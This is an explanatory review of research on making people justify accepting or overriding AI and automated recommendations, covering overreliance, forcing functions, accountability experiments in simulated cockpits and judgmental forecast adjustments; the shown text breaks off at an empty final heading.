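# Requiring people to justify accepting or overriding AI recommendations

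## What it means to require a reason for accepting or overriding AI advice

Under a justification requirement, a person must write or select a reason before their decision about a recommendation takes effect. Accepting a recommendation means going along with it, and overriding it means changing it or deciding against it. For example, a loan officer's screen might show an AI system's recommendation to decline an application, with Accept and Override buttons and a box labelled "Reason for your decision" below it. Neither button works until the officer has typed something in the box.

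Hospitals, government offices and classrooms all use versions of this requirement, sometimes for advice that comes from an older automated aid, a fixed rule or a written guideline instead of AI. Few experiments have tested the requirement with AI, so much of the evidence involves these other sources of advice.

### Why designers ask for reasons

The main worry is that people accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot answered about 46% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot available, accuracy rose to 71% when its answer was right and fell to about 31% when its answer was wrong. Those averages include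 people who never opened the chat. Among those who did, over 90% followed right advice and about 80% followed wrong advice, Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The third experiment paid people for correct answers and told them after each question how they had done, but this did not remove the pattern.

A newer worry concerns AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own but sometimes stop to ask permission, for instance before running a command or deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure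 proves little alone, since most requests are safe. But Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which a plainly dangerous command replaced one routine request partway through the session. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to defend replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have taken more care with projects of their own. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by waning attention.

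People's decisions also depend on what the prompt shows them. When the same agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans. A plan is easier to disagree with than a line of code, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that many permission prompts give people almost nothing to judge. Of 290 user reports about agents' handling of files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

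A reason box is one possible remedy, because writing a sentence, unlike clicking a button, is supposed to take some thought. The agent figures also suggest that this remedy would fail when someone faces hundreds of boxes in a session. That person will probably enter rote justifications just to get past the step, such as a stock phrase, a repeated sentence or random letters.

### Four outcomes, and why fewer acceptances can make things worse

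A person can accept or override an AI recommendation, which can be right or wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on these four combinations.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision, if only two choices exist |

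Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is overriding one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines both terms this way. Some researchers use them more loosely to mean accepting too many or too few recommendations overall, but that doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, which matters most here. Discernment, the acceptance rate for right recommendations minus the rate for wrong ones, measures this ability. Among the people who opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot, discernment was only a little over ten percentage points.

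An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the loan officer sees 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Every decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the correct result. The bank then adds a reason box, and the table shows two ways the officer might respond.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total acceptances | Correct decisions | Discernment |
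|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason box | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 | 15 points |
| Box makes the officer warier of all advice | 60 | 12 | 72 | 68 | 15 points |
| Box makes the officer check each case | 68 | 4 | 72 | 84 | 65 points |

Under both responses, acceptances fall from 92 to 72. Overreliance falls from 16 cases to 12 for the wary officer and to 4 for the checking officer. Yet the wary officer makes twelve more mistakes than before, while the checking officer makes four fewer. The wary officer does worse because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Each percentage point drop in acceptance of right recommendations means 0.8 fewer correct decisions, while each point drop for wrong recommendations means only 0.2 more. The box therefore reduces mistakes only if it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by more than four points for every point it cuts from acceptance of right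 advice. In general, if a share *p* of recommendations is right, the break-even ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). The ratio is nineteen to one when 95% of recommendations are right, so it is harder for added caution to help when the adviser is more accurate.

The number of recommendations a person accepts is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they judge the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a case in which seven of ten recommendations are right and a person accepts exactly seven. The person's final decisions could be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven they accept. The accuracy of the final decisions can also mislead, because a person can improve it by deferring more to a good adviser without getting better at catching its mistakes.

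Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people solve logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Some participants saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a warning to verify it, with its uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out. These changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by reducing all reliance, including useful reliance. Only the warning improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic problems. None of the changes required people to write a reason, but that requirement could easily have the same effect. Whether that would count as failure depends partly on the stakes. A hospital or a bank might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy if wrongly accepting advice does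 far more damage than wrongly overriding it.

### The design choices

The most consequential design choice is probably which decisions need a reason. A one-sided requirement applies to only one decision, usually overriding, while a two-sided requirement applies to both accepting and overriding. Writing a reason takes effort, so requiring one only for overrides makes accepting easier and gives an officer with a vague doubt a small incentive to ignore it. A two-sided requirement removes that difference. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, used a two-sided version with students revising their work with AI suggestions. They point out that ordinary writing assistants already make accepting easier, because one reply accepts the whole list of suggestions, while choosing among them takes a judgement and an action for each.

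People can give their reason as free text, a choice from a menu, or an answer to a pointed question. Free text shows the most about what the person was thinking but takes the longest. A menu is quick to use and its answers are easy to count, though the first item may be as easy to click without thinking as the Accept button. A pointed question narrows the task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "what assumption does this approval rest on?", which is harder to answer with a stock phrase than a general request for a reason. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, put questions of this type to people reviewing an AI system's plan for a piece of writing.

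The timing of the reason matters because people tend to defend what they have already chosen. A person may write a reason after choosing, or after seeing the advice but before choosing. A stricter design has the person record a view before the advice appears. Mitchell and colleagues favour this because it protects against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. It takes more time and removes one attraction of having an adviser, which is not having to work out every case alone.

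A supervisor might check the written reason the same day, an auditor might sample it a year later, or it might sit unread in a database. Tao and colleagues mention university instructors in Australia who have students log every decision about AI output with a justification of 50 to 75 words. The instructors treat the log as a main piece of assessed work, so the students know someone will read it.

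Designers must finally decide how strictly and how often to require a reason. Some systems let the user leave the box empty, and others accept a single full stop. Experience with agents suggests asking sparingly. Mitchell and colleagues would reserve their pointed questions for high-stakes moments, and *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes extra confirmation for requests whose consequences are hard to undo.

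These choices reflect two ideas about how a required reason might improve a decision. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain one's decision to someone who may judge it, and it could make people check more carefully beforehand. Self-explanation is explaining material to oneself, which often improves understanding and could expose a gap in the advice or in one's own grasp of it. Unlike accountability, self-explanation could work even if nobody would ever read the reason.

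### Cognitive forcing functions

Researchers who study AI advice usually class the justification requirement as a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative. Most later work on forcing functions for AI advice cites the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021).

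The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap, but it misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Two comparison designs showed the recommendation and an explanation straight away. In the three forcing designs, participants either made their own decision before seeing the advice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked to ask for it.

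When the AI's advice was wrong, participants chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time in the comparison designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They found the correct ingredient 8% of the time in the comparison designs and 27% in the forcing designs. Roughly a quarter in both groups picked some other wrong ingredient, so overriding bad advice does not guarantee a good decision when there are more than two options. People who had no AI found the correct ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

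Across all questions, however, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy. Participants identified the ingredient 57% of the time, against 56% in the comparison designs. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% on questions where the advice was right. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, this small loss would have cancelled most of the large gain on questions where the advice was wrong. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

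None of the three designs asked anyone to write or select a reason. The researchers also ran three exploratory designs but left them out of the paper. Later papers sometimes suggest otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, write that Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by requiring users to consider explicitly why an AI suggestion might be wrong, which no reported design did. The error matters because waiting, deciding first and asking for advice all change when the advice arrives, or whether it arrives at all. A reason box typically leaves the advice on the screen, and a person can fill it in by paraphrasing the AI's own explanation. The 2021 result supports trying written reasons but doesn't show that they work.

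Forcing functions have also not worked in every later study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They failed most clearly among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking.

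## Operators of simulated cockpits who expect to account for their decisions

Unlike forcing functions, which change the screen in front of a person, accountability changes what the person expects to happen after a decision. Psychologists had studied accountability for more than ten years before anyone tried it on people working with automated aids, and they already knew that it can improve judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

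### Accountability before automation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known early experiments in the 1980s. In one, participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People tend to give too much weight to what they read first, which psychologists call the primacy effect. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgement showed less of this effect, as Wilkins (2019) recounts in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Those who learned this only after reading the evidence showed the usual effect. In Tetlock's other experiments, accountable people were less likely to blame someone's character for behaviour that circumstances explained, and they handled information more thoroughly and self-critically.

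Tetlock also asked people for their views on contested political questions and varied what they knew about the person they would have to answer to. People who knew that person's politics shifted their stated views towards them, while people who didn't considered more sides of the question. Both reactions make sense as preparation for an awkward conversation. Agreeing with the listener is the easiest defence, but it requires knowing what the listener thinks. People who don't know have to imagine objections from several directions and check whether their view holds up.

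People react differently again if they have already committed to an opinion. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, some participants learned that they would have to justify their opinion only after stating it. They focused on defending what they had said and thought less flexibly about the other side. Skitka later led much of the cockpit research described below.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this literature and concluded that only a narrow kind of accountability reliably produces careful, self-critical thought. Before people form an opinion, they must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience. They must not know the audience's views, and the audience must care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. It also helps if the audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate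 reason to ask.

The condition about how people reach a decision rests on the distinction between process accountability, where someone judges how a person decided, and outcome accountability, where someone judges only how things turned out. A bank could ask its loan officers whether they compared the AI recommendation with the applicant's payslips, or it could count how many of their loans went bad. The count includes luck, even though it seems more objective, and it gives officers a motive to keep defending a failing loan. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less inclined to go on funding a failing course of action when they expected others to judge their decision process.

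Process accountability also has a weakness, because if the process is a list of steps, people can perform them without thinking. Whether process accountability produces better judgement in every kind of task is also less settled than the 1999 review might suggest. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on decisions under scrutiny, takes up the comparison as a research question.

Real workplaces often fail to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Wilkins points out that employees usually know who will judge them, and probably know what that person wants to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress either the most accurate information or information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. Hall (2015), reviewing research on accountability in organisations,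 lists other bad results, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and distorted performance evaluations. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always affects decisions but does not always improve them. He considers it a mistake to treat accountability as a single thing that a person has more or less of, since its effects depend on who answers to whom, for what and under what rules.

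Whether accountability makes people accept more or less AI advice would then depend on whom they answer to. If a manager has just bought an AI system and wants staff to use it, accountable employees might accept more of its recommendations, including wrong ones. They might accept fewer if the manager is known to distrust the system. In neither situation would they get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because they can satisfy the manager without looking at the case.

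### The flight task and its planted failures

Research on automation began when researchers suspected that pilots had stopped checking the aircraft computers that had taken over much of their navigation and fault detection. They called the result automation bias and distinguished two errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. Commission errors are a form of overreliance. Omission errors are too in a looser sense, because the person relied on the lack of an alert.

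*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task her group gave students. The screen had four parts. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. The second showed a map on which the student's aircraft passed a series of markers, and the student had to press a button at each one. The third showed four gauges. When one moved into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returned to normal. In the fourth, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response.

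Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, half of the students with the aid and half without. The flights included 100 events. The aid failed to give a prompt it should have given on six of these, and gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map on six others. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate, so the right choice was to follow an instrument whenever it disagreed with the aid.

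| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved students' overall performance, but students who had it missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed almost all of them. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. If every correct response to a properly announced event counts as an acceptance, their discernment was roughly 29 percentage points, which is poor given that they had a perfectly reliable way to check the aid on the same screen.

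The students estimated that the aid gave the right directive about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why accountability seemed worth trying. If people check less because they feel that the machine has taken over the duty, having to answer for the result in an interview might make them feel responsible again.

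Simply telling people to check the aid's directives had very little effect. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students did the same kind of task over four flights, working alone or in pairs. In training, some learned that they could verify the directives, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to verify and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

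Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. Students who had to verify followed 3.3 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Students who had heard about the errors followed 2.6. None of the measures reduced omission errors. The on-screen prompt is the closest thing in these experiments to a badly designed justification requirement. It appeared at the right moment with the right instruction, but students could ignore it without consequence.

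### Accountable students and accountable pilots

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students in the simulated flight accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not expect to account for themselves, and Wilkins's review adds that performance also improved. The omission and performance results matter because students could have avoided commission errors by distrusting everything the aid said, like the wary loan officer in the earlier example.

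In the experiment, omission errors came from lapses of attention, while commission errors came partly from not taking the other instruments into account and partly from a belief that the aid's judgement was superior. Accountability could plausibly help with the lapses and the neglected instruments, because a person who expects questions has a reason to keep looking. It is less clear why it would change the belief in the aid's superior judgement, since someone who holds that belief might think "the computer told me to" is a good answer for the interviewer.

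The flight task also made careful checking unusually effective. A student who doubted a directive could look at the gauge and know for certain whether it was correct. Most users of AI advice cannot check it so conclusively. A loan officer who doubts a recommendation can reread the file, but it will not show for certain whether the applicant will repay, so the same increase in effort would probably catch fewer mistakes.

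The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners, whose instruments are computer displays, fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. But in a further analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors than those who did not.

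The second comparison can't establish that accountability works when people take it to heart, because the researchers didn't assign the feeling of accountability. They did decide which pilots to make accountable, so those groups should have differed only by chance in skill, experience and conscientiousness. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often, in which case giving a careless pilot the feeling would change nothing. Pilots' descriptions of their own attitudes may also depend on how they think the flight went. And the researchers made this comparison after the planned one had failed, when a search through many possible comparisons can turn up a difference by luck. The finding is a reasonable hypothesis for another experiment, but the only part of the study that tested a way of making pilots accountable found no benefit.

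*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier conference paper, reported on two groups of people in a simulated cockpit and found less automation bias among those who "perceived themselves as accountable". This result is open to the same doubts as the pilot result because it also concerns perceived accountability. The paper came from the same small group of researchers, so it adds little independent support.

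Accountability helped students but showed no effect on pilots. Experiments with working pilots tend to be small, so this one may have missed a moderate effect. The pilots may also have been accountable already. An airline pilot answers to an employer, a regulator and the passengers, and has probably spent years explaining decisions to instructors and examiners, so one more interview adds little. For a student earning course credit, who answers to nobody, the promise of an interview is a large change. If this explanation is right, the student experiments overstate what an extra layer of accountability would do for doctors, judges or loan officers.

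### Later tests, including two with AI

In a 2019 review, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automation, one of which was the 2000 cockpit experiment. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), tested 52 undergraduates on a simulated combat task in which an automated aid helped them tell friends from enemies. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

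Accountability therefore seemed to protect people from a bad adviser, though the experiment had few students for a comparison of four combinations of reliability and accountability. Accountable students may have become better at spotting wrong advice, or they may have trusted all the advice less, which does little harm when the adviser is poor. By the formula given earlier, the break-even ratio for general caution is 1.5 to one with an aid that is right 60% of the time, four to one with an 80% aid, and almost sixteen to one with the aid in Skitka's task. Accountability may therefore not help people who work with a more reliable aid.

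In Wilkins's own experiment, forty students played a sixteen-minute game in which they ran a hospital alongside a computer-controlled one. They could treat patients with their own doctors, nurses and surgeons or lend staff to the other hospital. The program running that hospital tended to lend back as much as it received. Before playing, half of the students read that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) describes the experiment as a test of accountability with an AI system, which overstates the sophistication of a program that mostly copied its partner.

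The accountable students lent staff about 14 times on average, compared with about 9 times for the others. With accountability, the computer's hospital treated 58 patients instead of 53, and the students' own hospital treated 80 instead of 83. The two hospitals together treated 138 patients with accountability and 136 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accountable students felt no better prepared to justify their decisions and reported no more effort or mental strain than the others.

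So accountability changed what people did without clearly improving the result. One explanation that fits the older research well is that sharing is easy to defend to an interviewer, so a student who expects to explain a strategy may prefer one that sounds cooperative. The two groups also differed in more than accountability. Wilkins told the other students that a hard drive had failed and the computer was not recording data, and left an unplugged drive beside it to support the story. Those students expected no interview, but they also believed their session was useless for research, and either belief could have affected how they played. The game also involved no advice that a student could accept or override, so it provides little evidence about overreliance.

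*Check the box!* (2023) comes closer to ordinary office use of AI. Participants chose among job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI system's recommendations. Beforehand, some received general information, some read that the system could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. People verified more after reading about errors but, contrary to what the researchers expected, not after reading about their responsibility. Those who verified more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

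The researchers distinguish responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability. Their participants learned that the decision was theirs, which is weaker than expecting an interviewer to ask about it. The result is still useful because organisations often put a notice on the screen to remind staff that the final decision is theirs. It also agrees with Skitka's training experiment from more than twenty years earlier. Students in that experiment improved after learning how automated aids mislead people, which gave them something to look for, while a bare instruction to verify did not clearly help.

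Researchers have recently begun to study how accountability changes the appeal of AI advice. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare managers' internal operating decisions with their reporting decisions, for which they are more accountable to others. They argue that people who anticipate a third party's preferences may sometimes decide less well, and that managers may consider how much that party values an algorithm's advice. This is Tetlock's conformity problem in a new setting. If auditors or investors regard an algorithm as objective, following its advice becomes the safest choice to justify.

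*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a preregistered experiment, should give more direct evidence. Participants predict demand for a product from two numerical features, with or without an AI forecasting tool. The researchers separately vary how much participants trust the tool and how accountable they are for its errors. The experiment began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027. Until this or a similar study has results, the best evidence that accountability reduces overreliance comes from students in a simulated cockpit in 2000, who used an automated aid that was not AI.

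### Expecting an interview and filling in a box

Participants in these experiments expected to explain themselves once, at the end. None had to write or select a reason for each decision, so a designer who cites these experiments in support of a reason box is relying on an analogy.

Skitka's first group of students faced an event roughly every 40 seconds, and a gauge stayed in its red zone for only ten seconds. Nobody could have typed a sentence about each event while also steering. A justification box takes time at every decision it applies to, but an expected interview takes no time during the task. It still covers every decision, because the person can't tell which ones the interviewer will ask about.

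Students can also predict the question they must answer in the box. When the aid announces that the second gauge is in its red zone, a student could type "second gauge in red zone" without looking at the gauge. A reader could not tell whether the student had checked it or was giving a rote justification. An interviewer could instead ask what the gauge showed at that moment, or why the student ignored the map. Not knowing which questions to expect is close to what made Tetlock's participants examine their own views.

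The timing of the box is less of a problem than it first appears, because after the first few cases people know it is coming and could think of their reason before deciding. Someone who fills it in without having done so is in the position of Tetlock's committed participants and may simply defend the choice. Whether people think ahead presumably depends on whether a weak reason has consequences. A supervisor who reads some entries and asks about them would make the box a form of process accountability. If nobody reads the entries, people will eventually find out that weak reasons have no consequences.

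This last point also limits what the interview experiments can show about long use. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short. His own participants had to believe for only 15 minutes that they would be interviewed, whereas someone who works with an AI system for a year will learn how often anyone asks for an explanation.

Finally, a reason box cannot prevent most omission errors, because it opens only when the system makes a recommendation, and these errors occur when the system gives no alert. The students who missed unannounced events would never have seen a box for them. The expectation of an interview, by contrast, applied to the whole flight, including gauges for which the aid gave no prompt.

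## Forecasters and analysts who must justify departing from a formula

Some business forecasters must give a reason for individual decisions, which nobody in the simulated cockpits had to do. In many companies, software predicts each product's sales from its past sales, and a planner can then change the number. The software in the research below uses a statistical formula, not AI, but the planner, like the loan officer, still chooses between accepting a recommendation and overriding it. Forecasters often make good forecasts worse by changing them, whereas Skitka's students erred by following bad directives. Requiring reasons only for changes therefore makes more sense here than it would in a cockpit.

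### Goodwin's three remedies

Paul Goodwin, a British management scientist, tested such a requirement in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). Earlier research had found that people change reliable statistical forecasts for no good reason, and that when a special event such as a sales promotion does call for a change, they ignore the statistical forecast instead of starting from it.

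Goodwin tried three remedies. The first made the statistical forecast the default, so participants had to explicitly request a change before making one. The second required them to record a reason for any change. In the third, they gave the size of the adjustment instead of a complete new forecast. The first two led participants to make better use of the statistical forecasts and predict more accurately. The third was less successful.

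Armstrong and colleagues (2015) report in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* that the experiment had 48 participants. Those without special instructions changed 85% of the forecasts, and their median error was 10%. Those who had to pick a reason from a list changed 35%, and their median error was 3.6%.

Armstrong and colleagues add that in both cases the adjusted forecasts were 2.8% less accurate than the original ones, which cannot be true of both groups when one group's error is nearly three times the other's. Perhaps 2.8% was the error of the untouched statistical forecasts. If so, people who had to give a reason still did slightly worse than if they had changed nothing. Also, if the median covers all the forecasts, and people left 65% of them alone, it mostly reflects the quality of the formula. The changes to the other 35% could have been excellent or terrible without moving it much.

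The simple request succeeded even though it takes only a little effort and no thought about why the forecast is wrong. If it also cut needless changes, some of the benefit of requiring a reason probably came from the extra step rather than from anything people realised while choosing one. Picking a reason from a list does not demand much thought either. An organisation that only wants fewer changes might get most of the benefit from a confirmation button, but it would have no record of why people made the remaining changes.

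Other remedies have had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study in which 21 managers adjusted 99.7% of their pharmaceutical sales forecasts. After receiving feedback on the harm their adjustments did, the managers still adjusted 98.4%. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) used real Walmart sales data and showed people how the formula worked by breaking each forecast into a trend, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of events. This reduced harmful adjustments, but letting people adjust the individual parts produced the worst adjustments. People were most satisfied with the version that gave no explanation.

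### Why people change good forecasts

The best field evidence comes from Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their review meetings. People had adjusted 75% of the forecasts. The rate was 91% at a food manufacturer and only about 8% at a retailer, whose four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to produce each week. (Armstrong and colleagues give 91% as the rate for the whole collection, another reason to treat their figures for Goodwin's experiment with caution.)

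Many adjustments were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, then accept the rest because they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. Feddersen's review of the research adds other motives that have little to do with accuracy. Changing a forecast gives people a sense of ownership, lets them look competent and keeps their skills in practice in case the software fails. Departments also push forecasts up or down to suit their own plans.

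Other adjustments come from an honest mistake. Sales rise and fall partly at random, but people see patterns in the movements and find a story for each one. One forecaster said sales had jumped because customers stocked up before a price increase. Customers had not stocked up before the previous year's increase, which was explained by high interest rates. Fildes and Goodwin also retell an anecdote about the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported. US government bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and the same news channel attributed both movements to the capture.

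This habit is a serious problem for a justification requirement, because a person who can explain anything can always give a reason. Rumours cause the same problem. Feddersen describes an experiment in which participants kept acting on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time. Someone could sincerely write "I heard that demand is about to rise", and a reviewer would probably accept it. A written reason might even make a bad change more persuasive, because people prefer manually adjusted forecasts, especially when they come with a human explanation.

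Forecasters sometimes have information that the formula leaves out. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, probably because a forecaster who makes a big change risks embarrassment and so wants solid information first. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, partly picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have reduced the error by more than 20 points.

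Forecasts made outside companies can also be too optimistic. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes an Australian committee of government and industry experts that adjusts statistical tourism forecasts by consensus. The committee's published forecasts for domestic tourism were too high. The textbook recommends making people document and justify their adjustments, though its example suggests that a group can agree on a reason and still be wrong.

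Knowledge of the field also matters. Armstrong and colleagues cite a review in which adjustments improved accuracy in six of eight studies when made by people with this knowledge, but in only one of seven when made by people without it.

Besides discouraging changes, recorded reasons can reveal confusion about what is being forecast. At the retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than the most likely level of sales, but they called both numbers "forecasts". If they had written a sentence explaining each change and someone had read it, the confusion would probably have come to light quickly.

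Companies rarely get this benefit. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for every adjustment, but none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed collected the information effectively. *Against your better judgment*, which draws on the same survey and case studies, recommends writing down justifications and checking how the adjustments turned out. The checking seems at least as important as the writing, because it would show a company, for example, that "promotion next month" is a good reason to adjust the forecast for one product and a poor one for another.

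Researchers have recently applied a related idea to AI systems that adjust forecasts themselves. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on a language model, that revises a statistical forecast. It can use only a limited set of actions and must support them with evidence. Requiring evidence is stricter than requiring a reason, because a plausible story about the sales graph would not be enough.

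### Bond ratings with and without an aid

Goodwin's participants had to justify only their changes. Robert Ashton, an accounting researcher, studied people who had to justify their judgements more generally. His participants predicted bond ratings, the grades that show how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Some had a mechanical aid, a simple formula that produced a rating.

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found that people relied on the aid when they did not have to justify their decisions, but relied on it less when they did, according to Hayes (2006), *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*. This justification requirement had the opposite effect to Goodwin's.

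Ashton attributes this to pressure. His title groups justification with financial incentives and feedback, and calls the effects of all three paradoxical. Each should improve performance by making people try harder, but the aid gives them a standard to beat, and they can beat a formula only by departing from it. People who have to explain a judgement may also feel that "I used the formula" sounds lazy, though the same kind of answer might have seemed a good excuse in the cockpit.

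Other experiments in Hayes's review fit this explanation. In one, paying people reduced their reliance on a simple rule for classifying cases. In another, auditors assessing the risk of fraud tended to ignore a computerised checklist's recommendation when they faced penalties. Departing from a good formula usually reduces accuracy. When students predicted how many games a team had won, seeing a formula's output improved their predictions, but they were still less accurate than the formula alone.

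A later experiment by Ashton (1992) was more favourable to justification. Auditors predicted bond ratings more accurately and consistently when they had to justify their decisions, and also when they had a formula to aid them. Consistency may explain both results. A formula weighs the same information in the same way every time, and a person who has to explain each rating may start to work similarly. Someone who already has the formula has less to gain from having to explain their ratings.

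Ashton's two experiments are compatible with justification helping people without a decision aid but not people with one, but the clearest test is Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*. They compared no requirement, a requirement to justify every judgement and a requirement to justify only disagreement with the aid. Justifying every judgement improved performance when people had no aid. When they had one, it improved neither their performance nor their agreement with the aid. The unaided benefit is uncertain, because a later psychology paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports a contrary result.

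Requiring people to justify only their disagreements with a decision aid made them agree with it more in every condition Jones and colleagues tested. The results partly supported the idea that this also led to better performance than requiring people to justify every decision. Jones and colleagues suggest the requirement as an easy way to give a decision aid more influence. Whether more influence is desirable depends on how often the aid is wrong and how well people spot its mistakes.

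### When a one-sided requirement pays

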